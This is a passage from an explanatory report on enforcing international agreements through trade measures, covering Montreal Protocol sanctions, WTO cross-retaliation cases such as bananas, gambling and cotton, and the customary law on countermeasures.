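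Trade played a smaller part. The committee proposed to ban some Russian exports, partly because Russia planned to sell recycled CFCs abroad for hard currency. Some developing countries tried to strengthen the ban, but their revisions made the wording more ambiguous. The final decision stopped Russia from re-exporting through other former Soviet states but did not clearly ban its direct sales to developing countries. Members adopted it "by consensus" over Russia's objection. Victor noted that, on one reading, this was the first substantial trade sanction under the Protocol. Russia was not yet a WTO member, so it could not challenge the decision there.

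Russia was still in breach in 1996, although it had begun limiting its exports that July. It stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign donors paid to close the plants. In 1997, members drew on the Russian experience when they adopted UNEP's *Article 4A*. It requires a member that is still producing a chemical after its phase-out date to stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it, which makes it harder to pass off newly made CFCs as recycled. At the same meeting, members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up import and export licences.

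This leniency was partly practical, because a suspended Russia could have gone on making CFCs outside the treaty, reporting less and with no plan to stop. Victor also found a political reason: many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade bans without knowing how they would meet their obligations, so they opposed tough penalties for members.

### Trade agreements that refer to the Protocol

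Some governments have since put ozone commitments into their trade agreements. A study by Abman and colleagues counted 44 such agreements. A longer version, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, gives separate results for joining and for use of the chemicals.

The analysis of joining covers how quickly countries ratified four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999. It excludes the original Protocol because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement mentioned ozone. Each trade agreement a country belonged to was associated with a 36 to 45 per cent higher chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, and a 14 to 33 per cent higher chance for the Copenhagen Amendment. Each ozone clause was associated with a further increase of 22 to 30 per cent for London and 34 to 180 per cent for Copenhagen. The estimates for the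 clauses are less certain than those for trade agreements in general, since their statistical strength depends on the model. A government that is opening its economy may sign trade agreements and ratify treaties for the same reasons, so these figures don't prove that the clauses caused the ratifications.

Abman and colleagues studied use of the chemicals under 265 trade agreements, comparing each signatory's consumption in the three years before and after signing. They measured consumption relative to the country's Montreal target, interpolating linearly between official deadlines. After agreements without an ozone clause, CFC use rose relative to target by about 70 per cent, or 980 tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does. They estimated that adding a clause had an effect twice as large in the opposite direction, so countries that signed with a clause finished further below their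 targets than they had started. For halons, the clause roughly cancelled the increase. It had no detectable effect on the use of HCFCs or methyl bromide relative to target.

Agreements with ozone clauses were most common in the 2000s and 2010s, when developing countries were phasing out many of these chemicals anyway. Measuring against a falling target deals with part of that problem, and the paper reports similar results after allowing for differences between years. According to the paper, it made no difference whether a clause was enforceable because most countries were already below their targets, so there was seldom a breach to punish.

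Countries generally used more HCFCs as their permitted CFC use fell, but signing an agreement with an ozone clause reversed that pattern. The clauses had no apparent effect on the later shift from HCFCs to HFCs. When a country's permitted HCFC use fell by 1 per cent, its HFC emissions rose by about 0.2 per cent, and signing trade agreements made that rise larger. The Protocol did not yet limit HFCs, so a country could comply with every ozone clause while adding to global warming.

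### Whether the bans fit trade law

A ban on imports from only some WTO members appears to break several GATT rules. It denies the excluded country most-favoured-nation treatment, and GATT generally forbids import and export bans. A country imposing such a ban has to defend it under Article XX, the list of general exceptions, which Nordhaus thought it unwise to rely on.

Two paragraphs of Article XX are relevant to the ban. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided that the government also restricts production or consumption at home. A measure that fits either paragraph must also satisfy Article XX's opening clause, which forbids applying it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions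 prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

The Shrimp–Turtle case shows how these tests work. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not make their fleets protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body, which heard appeals, accepted that turtles are an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban related to conserving them. It also accepted that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on another country's policies.

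The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme it used at home, whatever their conditions, and it turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country of origin lacked approval. It had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. The United States then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it, ruling that the talks had to be serious but didn't have to produce a treaty.

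Article 4 would do well on these tests. CFCs cause the harm directly, members restrict their own production, and the bans came out of negotiations open to every country. The exemption for outsiders that prove compliance addresses the objection that defeated the first American ban. Even the abandoned rule on products made with CFCs might have been lawful, since the shrimp ban also depended on how a product was made. Nobody has tested these arguments. The OECD found no formal dispute over an environmental treaty's trade rules as of 1997, when the 24 countries outside the Protocol included no important producer or consumer of the chemicals.

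The same reasoning helps a sender much less when it penalises unrelated goods. In the earlier example, Estria could defend a ban on Norvian tuna as a measure to conserve tuna, but it would struggle to show that a duty on furniture related to conservation. Nordhaus's tariff on all imports has the same weakness, as would restrictions on steel or textiles meant to punish an AI violation.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

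Governments can avoid this uncertainty by asking WTO members for permission in advance. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that began in 2003, aims to stop rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Participants must certify their exports and may trade rough diamonds only with one another. A conflict diamond looks like any other, and the harm depends on who sold it, so the case for allowing the trade restrictions under Article XX is less obvious than for CFCs.

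In 2003 WTO members granted a waiver from the most-favoured-nation rule and from GATT's rules on import and export bans. They said the waiver was for legal certainty and did not decide whether the scheme needed it. A waiver formally requires support from three quarters of members, though in practice they decide by consensus. This is still easier than amending the most-favoured-nation rule, which every member must accept, so a waiver would have been a more realistic request for Nordhaus's club than his climate amendments.

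A waiver, however, expires. The first ran to the end of 2006, and members then extended it for six years at a time, with the 2018 decision extending it to the end of 2024. Each renewal gives opponents a chance to object, which is less of a risk for a small scheme covering one commodity than it would be for a general climate tariff.

The Kimberley Process has also been stricter with its participants than the Montreal Protocol has. It removed the Republic of Congo in 2004, when the government could not account for the origin of the diamonds it exported, and readmitted it in 2007. Excluding Congo was less risky than excluding Russia over CFCs would have been, because a country excluded from the Kimberley Process loses most of its legal buyers and its diamonds do no physical harm to anyone else.

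### Non-party measures in the plastics talks

In 2022 governments began negotiating a UN treaty on plastic pollution, and some advocates of a strong treaty have looked to the Montreal Protocol as a model. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a collection of such clauses, includes wording on imports of plastic precursors, materials, products and wastes from non-members. Supporters of a trade rule argue that without one, production would move to countries outside the treaty. Opponents consider it a trade barrier and say that any rule of this kind should be left to the WTO.

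The dispute is closely tied to a larger one over whether the treaty should limit plastic production at all, which Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers have resisted. A ban on trade with outsiders needs a list of things that members have agreed to control. It also needs the largest producers to join. If they stayed out, members would be cutting themselves off from their main suppliers, as in the early stages of the tipping example. So many traded goods contain plastic or are packaged in it that a broad product rule could run into the same detection problem that ended the plan for goods made with CFCs.

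Talks on a plastics treaty ended without an agreed text in Busan in December 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. Governments met for one day in February 2026 to choose a new chair, but did not settle the rule on trade with outsiders or the rest of the treaty.

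## Cross-retaliation in the World Trade Organization

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which is lenient with members that break it, the World Trade Organization has a detailed procedure for punishing violations. Governments can sometimes use this procedure for cross-retaliation, which means suspending obligations under one WTO agreement in response to a breach of another. Cross-retaliation is the main working example of the shared-package route.

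The three relevant parts of the package are GATT and the other agreements on goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). Under GATS, members open industries such as banking and tourism to foreign suppliers. TRIPS obliges them to protect foreigners' patents, copyrights and designs. During the Uruguay Round, India, Brazil and other developing countries opposed cross-retaliation because they feared that rich governments would respond to the copying of medicines by imposing tariffs on developing countries' exports. In the three best-known cases, however, a developing country threatened a rich one with cross-retaliation.

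### From ruling to retaliation

Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) requires a member that believes another has broken the rules to win a ruling and then obtain authorisation before it retaliates. A panel hears the complaint, and its report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which every member has a seat, adopts it.

Within 30 days the losing member must say how it will comply. If it can't comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which the parties can agree on or leave to an arbitrator, who should normally allow no more than 15 months. If they later disagree about whether the loser has complied, another panel decides.

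If the losing member has not complied by the deadline, the complainant can demand talks on compensation, which usually means better access to the loser's market for other exports. Compensation is voluntary. Kessie (2003), in *Implementation and Enforcement*, a training course published by the UN's trade and development body, points out that a member offering it must offer it to all WTO members on equal terms, which makes it expensive.

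If 20 days pass without a deal, the complainant may ask the DSB for permission to suspend concessions or other obligations. The DSB must agree unless its members decide by consensus to refuse. Since the complainant would have to join that consensus, permission is practically automatic.

The losing member can delay retaliation by demanding arbitration over the amount or the choice of agreement, because the complainant cannot retaliate until the arbitrators decide. The original panellists usually act as arbitrators, and their decision is final. They are supposed to finish within 60 days of the end of the compliance period, but in the cotton dispute they took a year after Brazil asked them to resume the suspended arbitration.

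### Which agreement, and how much

Under Article 22.3 of the DSU, the complainant should first seek to suspend obligations in the same sector as the breach. If it considers that this is not "practicable or effective", it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. It may use a different agreement only if it considers that the original agreement offers no practicable or effective option and that the circumstances are "serious enough".

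These steps are very uneven because sectors differ in breadth. All goods count as one sector, so a government that wins a case about bananas can raise its duty on cheese without justifying the choice of a different product. Services are divided into eleven sectors, and intellectual property into categories such as copyright, patents and industrial designs.

Kessie recounts that the arbitrators in the bananas dispute took "practicable" to mean available and suited to the case, and "effective" to mean strong enough to induce compliance. They doubted that a small country's retaliation could ever be effective in this sense against a much larger country, so they decided that a small complainant need only consider where retaliation would harm the complainant least.

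Ecuador claimed that the choice was essentially its own, while the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, wanted Ecuador to prove that it had met every condition. The arbitrators rejected both positions in a decision reprinted in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002). They would check whether Ecuador had considered the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion, but the EC had to show that Ecuador had failed to do so.

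Retaliation must also be "equivalent" to the harm. Arbitrators estimate how much trade the complainant would have if the losing side had complied by the deadline, and subtract the trade it actually has. When the EC kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, for instance, the arbitrators estimated how much beef the United States would have sold if the ban had ended on 13 May 1999, and did not count losses from earlier years.

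If an import ban costs the complainant $20 million a year for ten years, and litigation and the time allowed for compliance take up the first five, the complainant can retaliate for at most $100 million of its $200 million loss. This is far weaker than the permanent punishment in Limão's model. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, found that arbitrators treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but generally give priority to restoring the balance of concessions when they set its level. A government that values its illegal measure enough can therefore keep it and accept the tariffs.

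A different rule allows "appropriate" countermeasures against prohibited subsidies, such as those paid only on exports. In a dispute over Brazilian aircraft, arbitrators set the amount of countermeasures at the whole subsidy, regardless of what the complainant had lost. In a later case about American tax breaks for exporters, arbitrators added that a complainant could take the gravity of the breach into account but could not impose "manifestly punitive" measures.

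### Ecuador and the banana dispute

The EC's import rules favoured bananas from former European colonies over those from Latin America. After losing a WTO case in 1997, it introduced new rules in January 1999, and a panel found that these also broke both GATT and GATS. The United States, whose companies traded Latin American bananas, was one of two complainants that sought to retaliate, and it asked for $520 million a year. According to the European Commission's *European Communities import regime bananas*, the DSB authorised $191.4 million in April 1999, and the US put 100 per cent duties on a list of European products.

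Ecuador asked for $450 million that November. It proposed to restrict European wholesale traders and to stop protecting European sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical indications (protected place names such as Champagne). The proposal exempted the Netherlands and Denmark. Ecuador estimated the total damage to its economy at $1 billion, but the arbitrators refused to go beyond the $450 million it had formally requested.

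In March 2000 the arbitrators allowed Ecuador to retaliate by up to $201.6 million a year. Ecuador had to start with European consumer goods and wholesale services, and could suspend intellectual property rights only for any amount these did not cover. The arbitrators recognized that taxing imports of machinery and raw materials would hurt Ecuador's own industry. They treated cross-retaliation as a way to make up the shortfall, as arbitrators later did in the cotton case.

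Ecuador never used its authorisation. When the DSB granted it in May 2000, the Ecuadorian delegation said that it would keep seeking compensation to avoid sanctions, as Agence Europe reported in *WTO authorises Ecuador's sanctions against Union* (2000). In April 2001 the EC reached separate understandings with the United States and Ecuador, in which it promised to move to a tariff-only system by 2006.

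It's hard to tell how much Ecuador's threat contributed, since American duties on a similar value of trade had been in force for two years. The EC also wanted a WTO waiver to keep favouring bananas from its former colonies, and Ecuador could have blocked the waiver by refusing to join the consensus. WTO arbitrators who later examined the new tariff noted that members had adopted two waivers in November 2001 partly to carry out the understandings. Ecuador still had to bring another complaint over the replacement system, and the parties did not agree on a lasting solution until December 2009.

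### Why intellectual property appeals to small economies

Ecuador bought too little from European exporters to make them lower their prices, so its own buyers would have borne most of the cost of a penalty tariff.

Unlike a tariff, suspending copyright can make a recording cheaper for local buyers, while the foreign owner loses royalties. The owner may also have more political influence than the exporters who would be hurt by a small country's tariffs. A few record companies or drug manufacturers can easily organise to demand a settlement, especially if they fear that other countries will also suspend their rights.

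But lower costs don't give a small country more power. Authorisation releases it from its TRIPS obligations only towards the state in breach, and every other member must still protect the owners' rights, so it can't lawfully sell cheap copied discs worldwide. Its own population of a few hundred thousand will buy only a limited number. Its government must also value each copy to keep the total under the cap. Any business built on copying must close when the dispute ends, which discourages investment, and rights owners may sue under domestic law or an investment treaty.

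In *Cross-agreement retaliation in the WTO dispute settlement system*, Spadano (2008) called intellectual property the most promising field for cross-retaliation by developing countries, despite the legal, economic and administrative problems. He thought it was an interesting option for at least the largest of these countries. No country had practical experience of it at the time.

### Antigua and the gambling dispute

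Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 70,000 people in 2007, had built an online betting industry with many American customers. Managing IP reported in *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights* the government's claim that the industry had employed over 4,000 people at its peak and that American enforcement had cut this to fewer than 500. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO that the United States was breaking its GATS commitments.

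The Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the US had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services, whether or not it had meant to. The Appellate Body accepted that three American laws against remote betting were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The US still lost because it had not shown that its prohibitions applied equally to American companies. Another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let those companies take remote bets on horse races. The US had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 another panel found that it had not.

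Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year. In an October 2007 statement, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) put the loss at no more than $500,000 and pointed out that Antigua's figure was nearly four times the country's output. The arbitrators settled on $21 million.

The gap came largely from different assumptions about what the US would have done to comply. Antigua assumed that the US would have opened its whole market for remote gambling. Two of the three arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races, which would have been enough to remove the discrimination. The third disagreed in a separate opinion included in the WTO's decision, *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2007). Under the majority's method, the country in breach can reduce the penalty by pointing to the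 narrowest change that would have satisfied the ruling.

The arbitrators did accept Antigua's choice to retaliate in intellectual property. Antigua needed to show only that retaliation in services would not be practicable or effective, because Article 22.3 doesn't require a complainant to try goods before intellectual property. Intellectual Property Watch (2013) explained that Antigua had little to suspend in services without harming itself. The DSB authorised the retaliation in January 2013, more than five years after the arbitrators' decision. American officials spoke of piracy, and Antigua replied that retaliation authorised by the WTO was not piracy.

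Antigua had still not retaliated by June 2014, according to *Bark But No Bite* (2014). In January 2025 its government said that settling the dispute might take "another generation" and that hope was fading, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025). USTR lists the case as pending. At the arbitrators' estimate of $21 million a year, the harm would have totaled more than $350 million between the end of 2007 and the end of 2024.

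### Brazil's formula

Brazil challenged American subsidies that encouraged farmers to grow more cotton and lowered the world price. It also challenged two programmes as prohibited subsidies. Step 2 paid American mills and exporters to buy American cotton, and GSM-102 guaranteed loans to foreign buyers of American farm products.

After the Appellate Body ruled for Brazil in March 2005, Brazil asked to retaliate over these two programmes. According to USTR, Brazil requested about $3 billion, and the DSB would have automatically granted the full amount if the US had not asked for arbitration. Davey and Sapir report in *United States – Subsidies on Upland Cotton* that the US then introduced new fees for GSM-102 in 2005 and abolished Step 2 in February 2006. A further panel found these changes inadequate in December 2007, and the Appellate Body agreed in June 2008.

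The arbitrators' decision of August 2009 had two parts. Brazil would receive a fixed $147.3 million a year for the subsidies to cotton farmers. The National Cotton Council's *Summary of Arbitration Decision in Brazil WTO Case*, written for the American industry, explains that this came from an economic model in which the world cotton price would have been 9.4 per cent higher without the payments. For GSM-102, the amount would change every year with the volume of guarantees. Using Brazil's share of trade in 2008, the council simplified the formula to

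R = 1.034 × B + 0.099 × O,

where R is the extra retaliation allowed in a calendar year, B is the value of guaranteed sales to Brazilian buyers in the previous fiscal year and O is the value of guaranteed sales to buyers elsewhere.

Brazil also wanted to suspend obligations on intellectual property and services. It argued that 95 per cent of its imports from the United States were capital goods, industrial inputs and other essentials, so tariffs on them would hurt its own economy. The arbitrators thought Brazil could still direct a good deal of retaliation at other goods. They set a threshold of $409.7 million, to be updated as imports changed. Only retaliation above the threshold could apply to services or intellectual property, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*.

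With figures for the 2006 fiscal year, the formula gave $147.4 million and the total was $294.7 million, so Brazil could have retaliated only in goods trade. If the US guaranteed $100 million of sales to Brazilian buyers and $4 billion to others, the formula would give about $103 million plus $395 million. Adding the fixed sum would bring the total to about $646 million, which is $236 million above the original threshold.

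This design tied the penalty to the violation, because each extra billion dollars of guarantees outside Brazil added nearly $100 million to what Brazil could suspend. The trade lawyer Brendan McGivern (2009) objected that it also let the US take away Brazil's right to cross-retaliate by issuing fewer guarantees, even if the US went on subsidising cotton farmers. He also argued that the threshold would push complainants towards tariffs that damaged their own economies.

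The US guaranteed enough sales to take Brazil over the threshold. In March 2010 Brazil announced retaliation worth $829 million for the year. It published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs from April, accounting for $591 million, and prepared to apply the other $238 million to intellectual property and services. The day before the tariffs were due, the two governments announced an interim deal under which the US would pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and tighten the terms of GSM-102. The US stopped paying in 2013. Under a final agreement in October 2014, Brazil received another $300 million in return for closing the case.

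| Dispute | Yearly retaliation requested | Yearly retaliation allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the EC (bananas) | $450 million | $201.6 million | Not used; understanding in 2001 |
| Antigua against the US (gambling) | $3.4 billion | $21 million | Not used; no settlement by January 2025 |
| Brazil against the US (cotton) | About $3 billion for two programmes in 2005 | $147.3 million plus a variable sum; $829 million in all for 2010 | Not used; paid settlements in 2010 and 2014 |

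### Is the threat better than its use?

None of the three countries suspended any copyrights or patents. Supporters of cross-retaliation often conclude that it works better as a threat than in use, and their best evidence is that Brazil settled just before its tariffs were due to take effect. Imposed retaliation has worked poorly in some well-known cases. The EC kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite American duties that began in 1999, and the two sides eventually compromised on a quota for beef raised without hormones.

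But that comparison is unfair to actual retaliation. A government usually carries out a threat only after its opponent has refused to give in, so tariffs appear mainly in the hardest disputes. The banana case is also evidence for retaliation, since the EC made its deal with Ecuador while American tariffs were in force. Three cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that authorisation alone achieves little.

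The size of the threat, $829 million for Brazil and $21 million for Antigua, can't fully explain their different outcomes, because a smaller threat should also be cheaper to settle. The US paid Brazil $147.3 million a year, and could have offered Antigua half of its yearly award for about the cost of a few weeks of those payments.

A better explanation is that Brazil was likely to carry out its threat. It had a list of products, a starting date and a decree that allowed its government to suspend foreign intellectual property rights. Over 70 per cent of the planned retaliation was ordinary tariffs, which it knew how to impose. Antigua depended on American tourists and had to worry about how investors and the US would react. It also waited years without acting, so the US had good reason to expect it to keep waiting.

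The US also found it easier to pay to settle the cotton dispute than to change its gambling laws. It could fund Brazil's growers and put off reforming its subsidies until Congress next rewrote farm policy, whereas opening remote betting to Antigua would have meant changing or reinterpreting federal criminal law. In 2007 the US chose to withdraw its gambling commitment instead. It negotiated compensation with the EC, Japan and Canada but reached no such agreement with Antigua.

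Even Brazil did not obtain full compliance. The United States continued its cotton subsidies during the interim deal, and the West African countries whose farmers also suffered from low cotton prices received nothing from it. Paying the complainant may be a reasonable result in a dispute about lost exports, but it would be a poor one under a treaty meant to protect everyone, because the violator could pay off one injured state and continue to harm the rest.

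### The missing Appellate Body

A complainant can't ask for authorisation to retaliate until the DSB has adopted a ruling in its favour. Under Article 16.4 of the DSU, the DSB may not consider a panel report for adoption while an appeal is pending. Since 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing member can therefore halt the dispute by appealing to a body that can't hear the case, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void".

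The United States has long complained, including under earlier administrations, about how the system settled disputes. In July 2025 it again declined to support a proposal to fill the vacancies, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025). In April 2026 the EU complained that the WTO no longer guaranteed a binding two-stage review, as recorded in the European External Action Service's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026).

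The later stages still work if the DSB has adopted the ruling. Third World Network reported that, in a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, an arbitrator allowed the EU to retaliate by $13.64 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million it had requested. Indonesia sought authorisation against the EU in 2026 and met a formal objection. Antigua's authorisation also remains valid. Permission to retaliate is still automatic, but the losing side can now often prevent a case from reaching that stage.

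To get around this problem, the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in 2020. They promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration under Article 25 of the DSU. That article also applies the rules on compliance and retaliation to arbitration awards, so a member that wins can still ask to suspend concessions, including under another agreement.

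The United States does not take part in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Ecuador and the EU both do, so they could take a new banana dispute through to retaliation, but a country in Brazil's or Antigua's position would have no such guarantee against the US. The EU in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 passed laws allowing them to retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. If they did so without permission from the Dispute Settlement Body, they would need a legal justification from outside the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding.

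### A package made only of trade agreements

Article 22.3 authorises cross-retaliation by allowing suspension under "another covered agreement", here meaning only the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. All of them concern trade, though intellectual property is an awkward fit, and governments accepted them together when they joined. The EC therefore agreed in advance that if it broke the rules on bananas, its record companies might lose their rights in Ecuador. Norvia agreed to nothing similar about its furniture when it signed the tuna treaty, so Estria couldn't use this procedure to punish overfishing.

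Members can add agreements to the WTO package. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which entered into force in September 2025, restricts government support for illegal fishing and for fishing of overfished stocks. If Norvia had accepted it and subsidised such fishing, Estria could bring a complaint at the WTO. However, a state that expected to be punished under a new agreement could block it or decline to accept it, as with Nordhaus's climate amendments.

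The cap on retaliation would also have to change for a treaty that protects a public good. In the earlier ten-state climate example, a defector saved 4 and each of the other nine states lost 1. Under a rule of equivalence, one complainant could impose a penalty of only 1, and three could impose only 3, so the defector would still gain by cheating.

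## Mexico's soft-drink tax and the blockade of Qatar

No shared package of agreements covers Estria's duty on Norvian furniture. If nothing in the trade agreement justifies the duty either, Estria has to defend it as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out the rules for countermeasures. Courts and arbitrators treat the main conditions as customary law, although the articles aren't a treaty. Customary law binds states through general practice, without their signature. Mexico invoked these rules to defend a tax on soft drinks, and four Arab states invoked them to defend cutting off Qatar in 2017.

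### The conditions for a countermeasure

The sender may act only after a breach, and it judges at its own risk whether one has occurred. If Norvia turned out to have stayed within its quota, Estria would be the only state in breach, even if its mistake was honest. Estria may act only against Norvia, and only to make it stop overfishing and repair the damage. It may not lawfully aim to punish Norvia, so it must end the duty once Norvia has done both. As far as possible, Estria should also choose measures it can reverse, such as a duty, which it can easily lower again.

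Before acting, Estria must call on Norvia to comply, notify it of the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as freezing bank deposits that Norvia might otherwise withdraw. If Norvia has stopped overfishing and a court that can issue binding decisions is hearing the dispute, Estria must suspend the duty, unless Norvia fails to cooperate with the court in good faith.

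The countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. *Countermeasures* describes two rulings that show how loose this test is. In the 1970s, France refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles in response. In 1978 arbitrators accepted this, although it was economically harsher than France's refusal, because the principle at stake mattered to American agreements with many other countries. They admitted their assessment was very approximate, and one of them had serious doubts about it.

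The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, was stricter in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had broken a 1977 treaty by refusing to complete a joint project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Because the gravity of the breach counts, a countermeasure may be able to exceed the sender's own losses, which the WTO's rule of equivalence would not allow. In the ten-state climate example, a state that lost 1 could argue for a penalty larger than 1, though nobody can say in advance how much larger.

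Article 50 lists obligations that a countermeasure may not affect: the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms (rules that states can't override even by treaty). A furniture duty affects none of these, but a ban on food or medicine could. The sender must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two states. If the trade agreement provides for arbitration, Estria may withhold the low tariff, but it must still take part in the arbitration and defend that decision.

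Finally, under Article 55, special rules replace the general ones, so states can agree in a treaty to give up countermeasures or use a different procedure. The commission's commentary gives the WTO's retaliation procedure as an example.

### Who may act when a duty is owed to everyone

The articles let an "injured" state take countermeasures. When a treaty duty is owed to a whole group, Article 42 counts a member as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every member's position. Article 60 lets a member suspend a treaty on its own in the same two situations. Estria's boats depend on the tuna, so it has a good claim to be specially affected. A breach of a disarmament treaty may injure every member, since each relied on the others to disarm.

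Climate treaties fit less well, because the more evenly a harm is spread, the harder it is for any state to show that it is injured. In the ten-state example, the defector harms the other nine equally, so none of them is specially affected, and one missing emissions cut out of ten hardly changes everyone's position.

Article 48 partly fills this gap. If a duty protects a collective interest of the group, or is owed to the whole international community, any state to which it is owed may demand that the violator stop and make reparation to the victims. The articles do not settle whether such a state may also take countermeasures. In 2000 the commission's rapporteur supported allowing them, and the commission provisionally agreed, but a few influential governments objected strongly. The final text of Article 54 says only that these states may take "lawful measures".

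Without this power, there might be nobody to respond when a government abuses its own people or damages something that belongs to no one. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers, or that many separate countermeasures would together overwhelm the target. In the climate example, deterrence depends on the combined penalties, since nine penalties of 1 would outweigh the defector's gain of 3.

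Governments had acted on this basis well before 2001. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand adopted trade sanctions at Britain's request. The Europeans also suspended Argentina's rights under separate agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb, to which GATT's security exception did not apply. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without the twelve months' notice that an aviation agreement required. It said President Milošević's government had forfeited its right to notice because of his human rights record.

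The commission concluded in 2001 that such practice was sparse and involved only a few states. It also noted that some governments had avoided claiming a right to countermeasures. The Netherlands, for example, cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982 after a crackdown on the opposition.

Opinion has moved since then. *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request* (Schack 2023) found that states' views varied wildly, but that the most recent statements clearly favoured allowing at least some collective countermeasures. Many of those statements concern cyber operations, where an attacked state may want technical help from its allies, so they offer less support for trade sanctions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU considered confiscating Russian central bank assets to pay for reconstruction. That would arguably have violated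 Russia's state immunity, and because Russia had not attacked the EU, the EU would have had to justify the violation as a third-party countermeasure. Confiscation is also hard to reverse. The EU eventually chose another approach.

### Mexico's tax on drinks made with corn syrup

Mexico and the United States disagreed in the 1990s about how much Mexican sugar the US had to admit under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel but complained that the US had blocked the appointment of panellists. Meanwhile, American corn syrup was replacing cane sugar in Mexican soft drinks. From January 2002 Mexico charged a 20 per cent tax on drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar.

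The US complained to the WTO rather than under NAFTA. A WTO panel found in 2005 that Mexico was taxing imported drinks and syrups more heavily than similar domestic products, in breach of GATT's rule of equal treatment.

Mexico defended the tax under GATT Article XX(d), which allows measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that do not conflict with GATT. The article's examples include customs enforcement and the protection of patents. Mexico argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the tax was meant to make the US obey it.

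The Appellate Body rejected this argument in March 2006. As Azaria (2022) explains in *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO*, it reasoned that the words "laws or regulations" refer to the domestic law of the member invoking the exception and do not include another member's international obligations. Estria could therefore use Article XX(d) to stop illegally caught tuna at its border under its own fisheries law, but not to enforce Norvia's treaty obligations.

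The Appellate Body also reasoned that if "laws" in Article XX(d) included international obligations, as Mexico argued, they would logically include WTO obligations. A member could then decide for itself that another had broken WTO rules and retaliate under Article XX(d) without the authorisation that the DSU requires. WTO panels would also have to decide whether members had broken NAFTA and other non-WTO treaties, which the Appellate Body said was not their function.

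Mexico had asked the WTO panel to decline jurisdiction over the case. The panel refused, and the Appellate Body upheld that refusal, as USTR's *Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages* records. Mexico also relied on the Chorzów Factory case of the 1920s, in which an international court said that a state can't complain of a breach if its own illegal act stopped the other side from complying or from going to the proper tribunal. The Appellate Body replied that applying this principle would require it to decide whether the US had complied with NAFTA. The trade-law blog post *Soda Pop!* (2006) concluded, on a first reading, that WTO judges had definitively refused to apply law from outside the WTO.

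That may overstate the ruling. As the European Communities pointed out during the case, Mexico had not justified the tax as a countermeasure under customary law. It relied on the wording of a GATT exception, which the Appellate Body then interpreted. A customary defence would have had a further weakness, because the tax applied to drinks from every country, not only American ones.

Mexico repealed the tax effective January 2007. In July 2006, the two governments had agreed to allow each other fixed duty-free quantities of sweetener until NAFTA freed the trade in 2008. The tax may have helped Mexico obtain some access to the American market a little earlier, but much of that access resulted from NAFTA's timetable.

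### The investors' claims over the same tax

After the WTO ruling, Mexico still faced claims over the tax from three groups of corn syrup producers. They brought the claims under Chapter 11 of NAFTA, which let investors from one member country seek damages from another member's government before arbitrators. Mexico told each tribunal that the tax was a lawful countermeasure against the United States.

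| Claimant and year of ruling | Why the defence failed | Damages |
|---|---|---|
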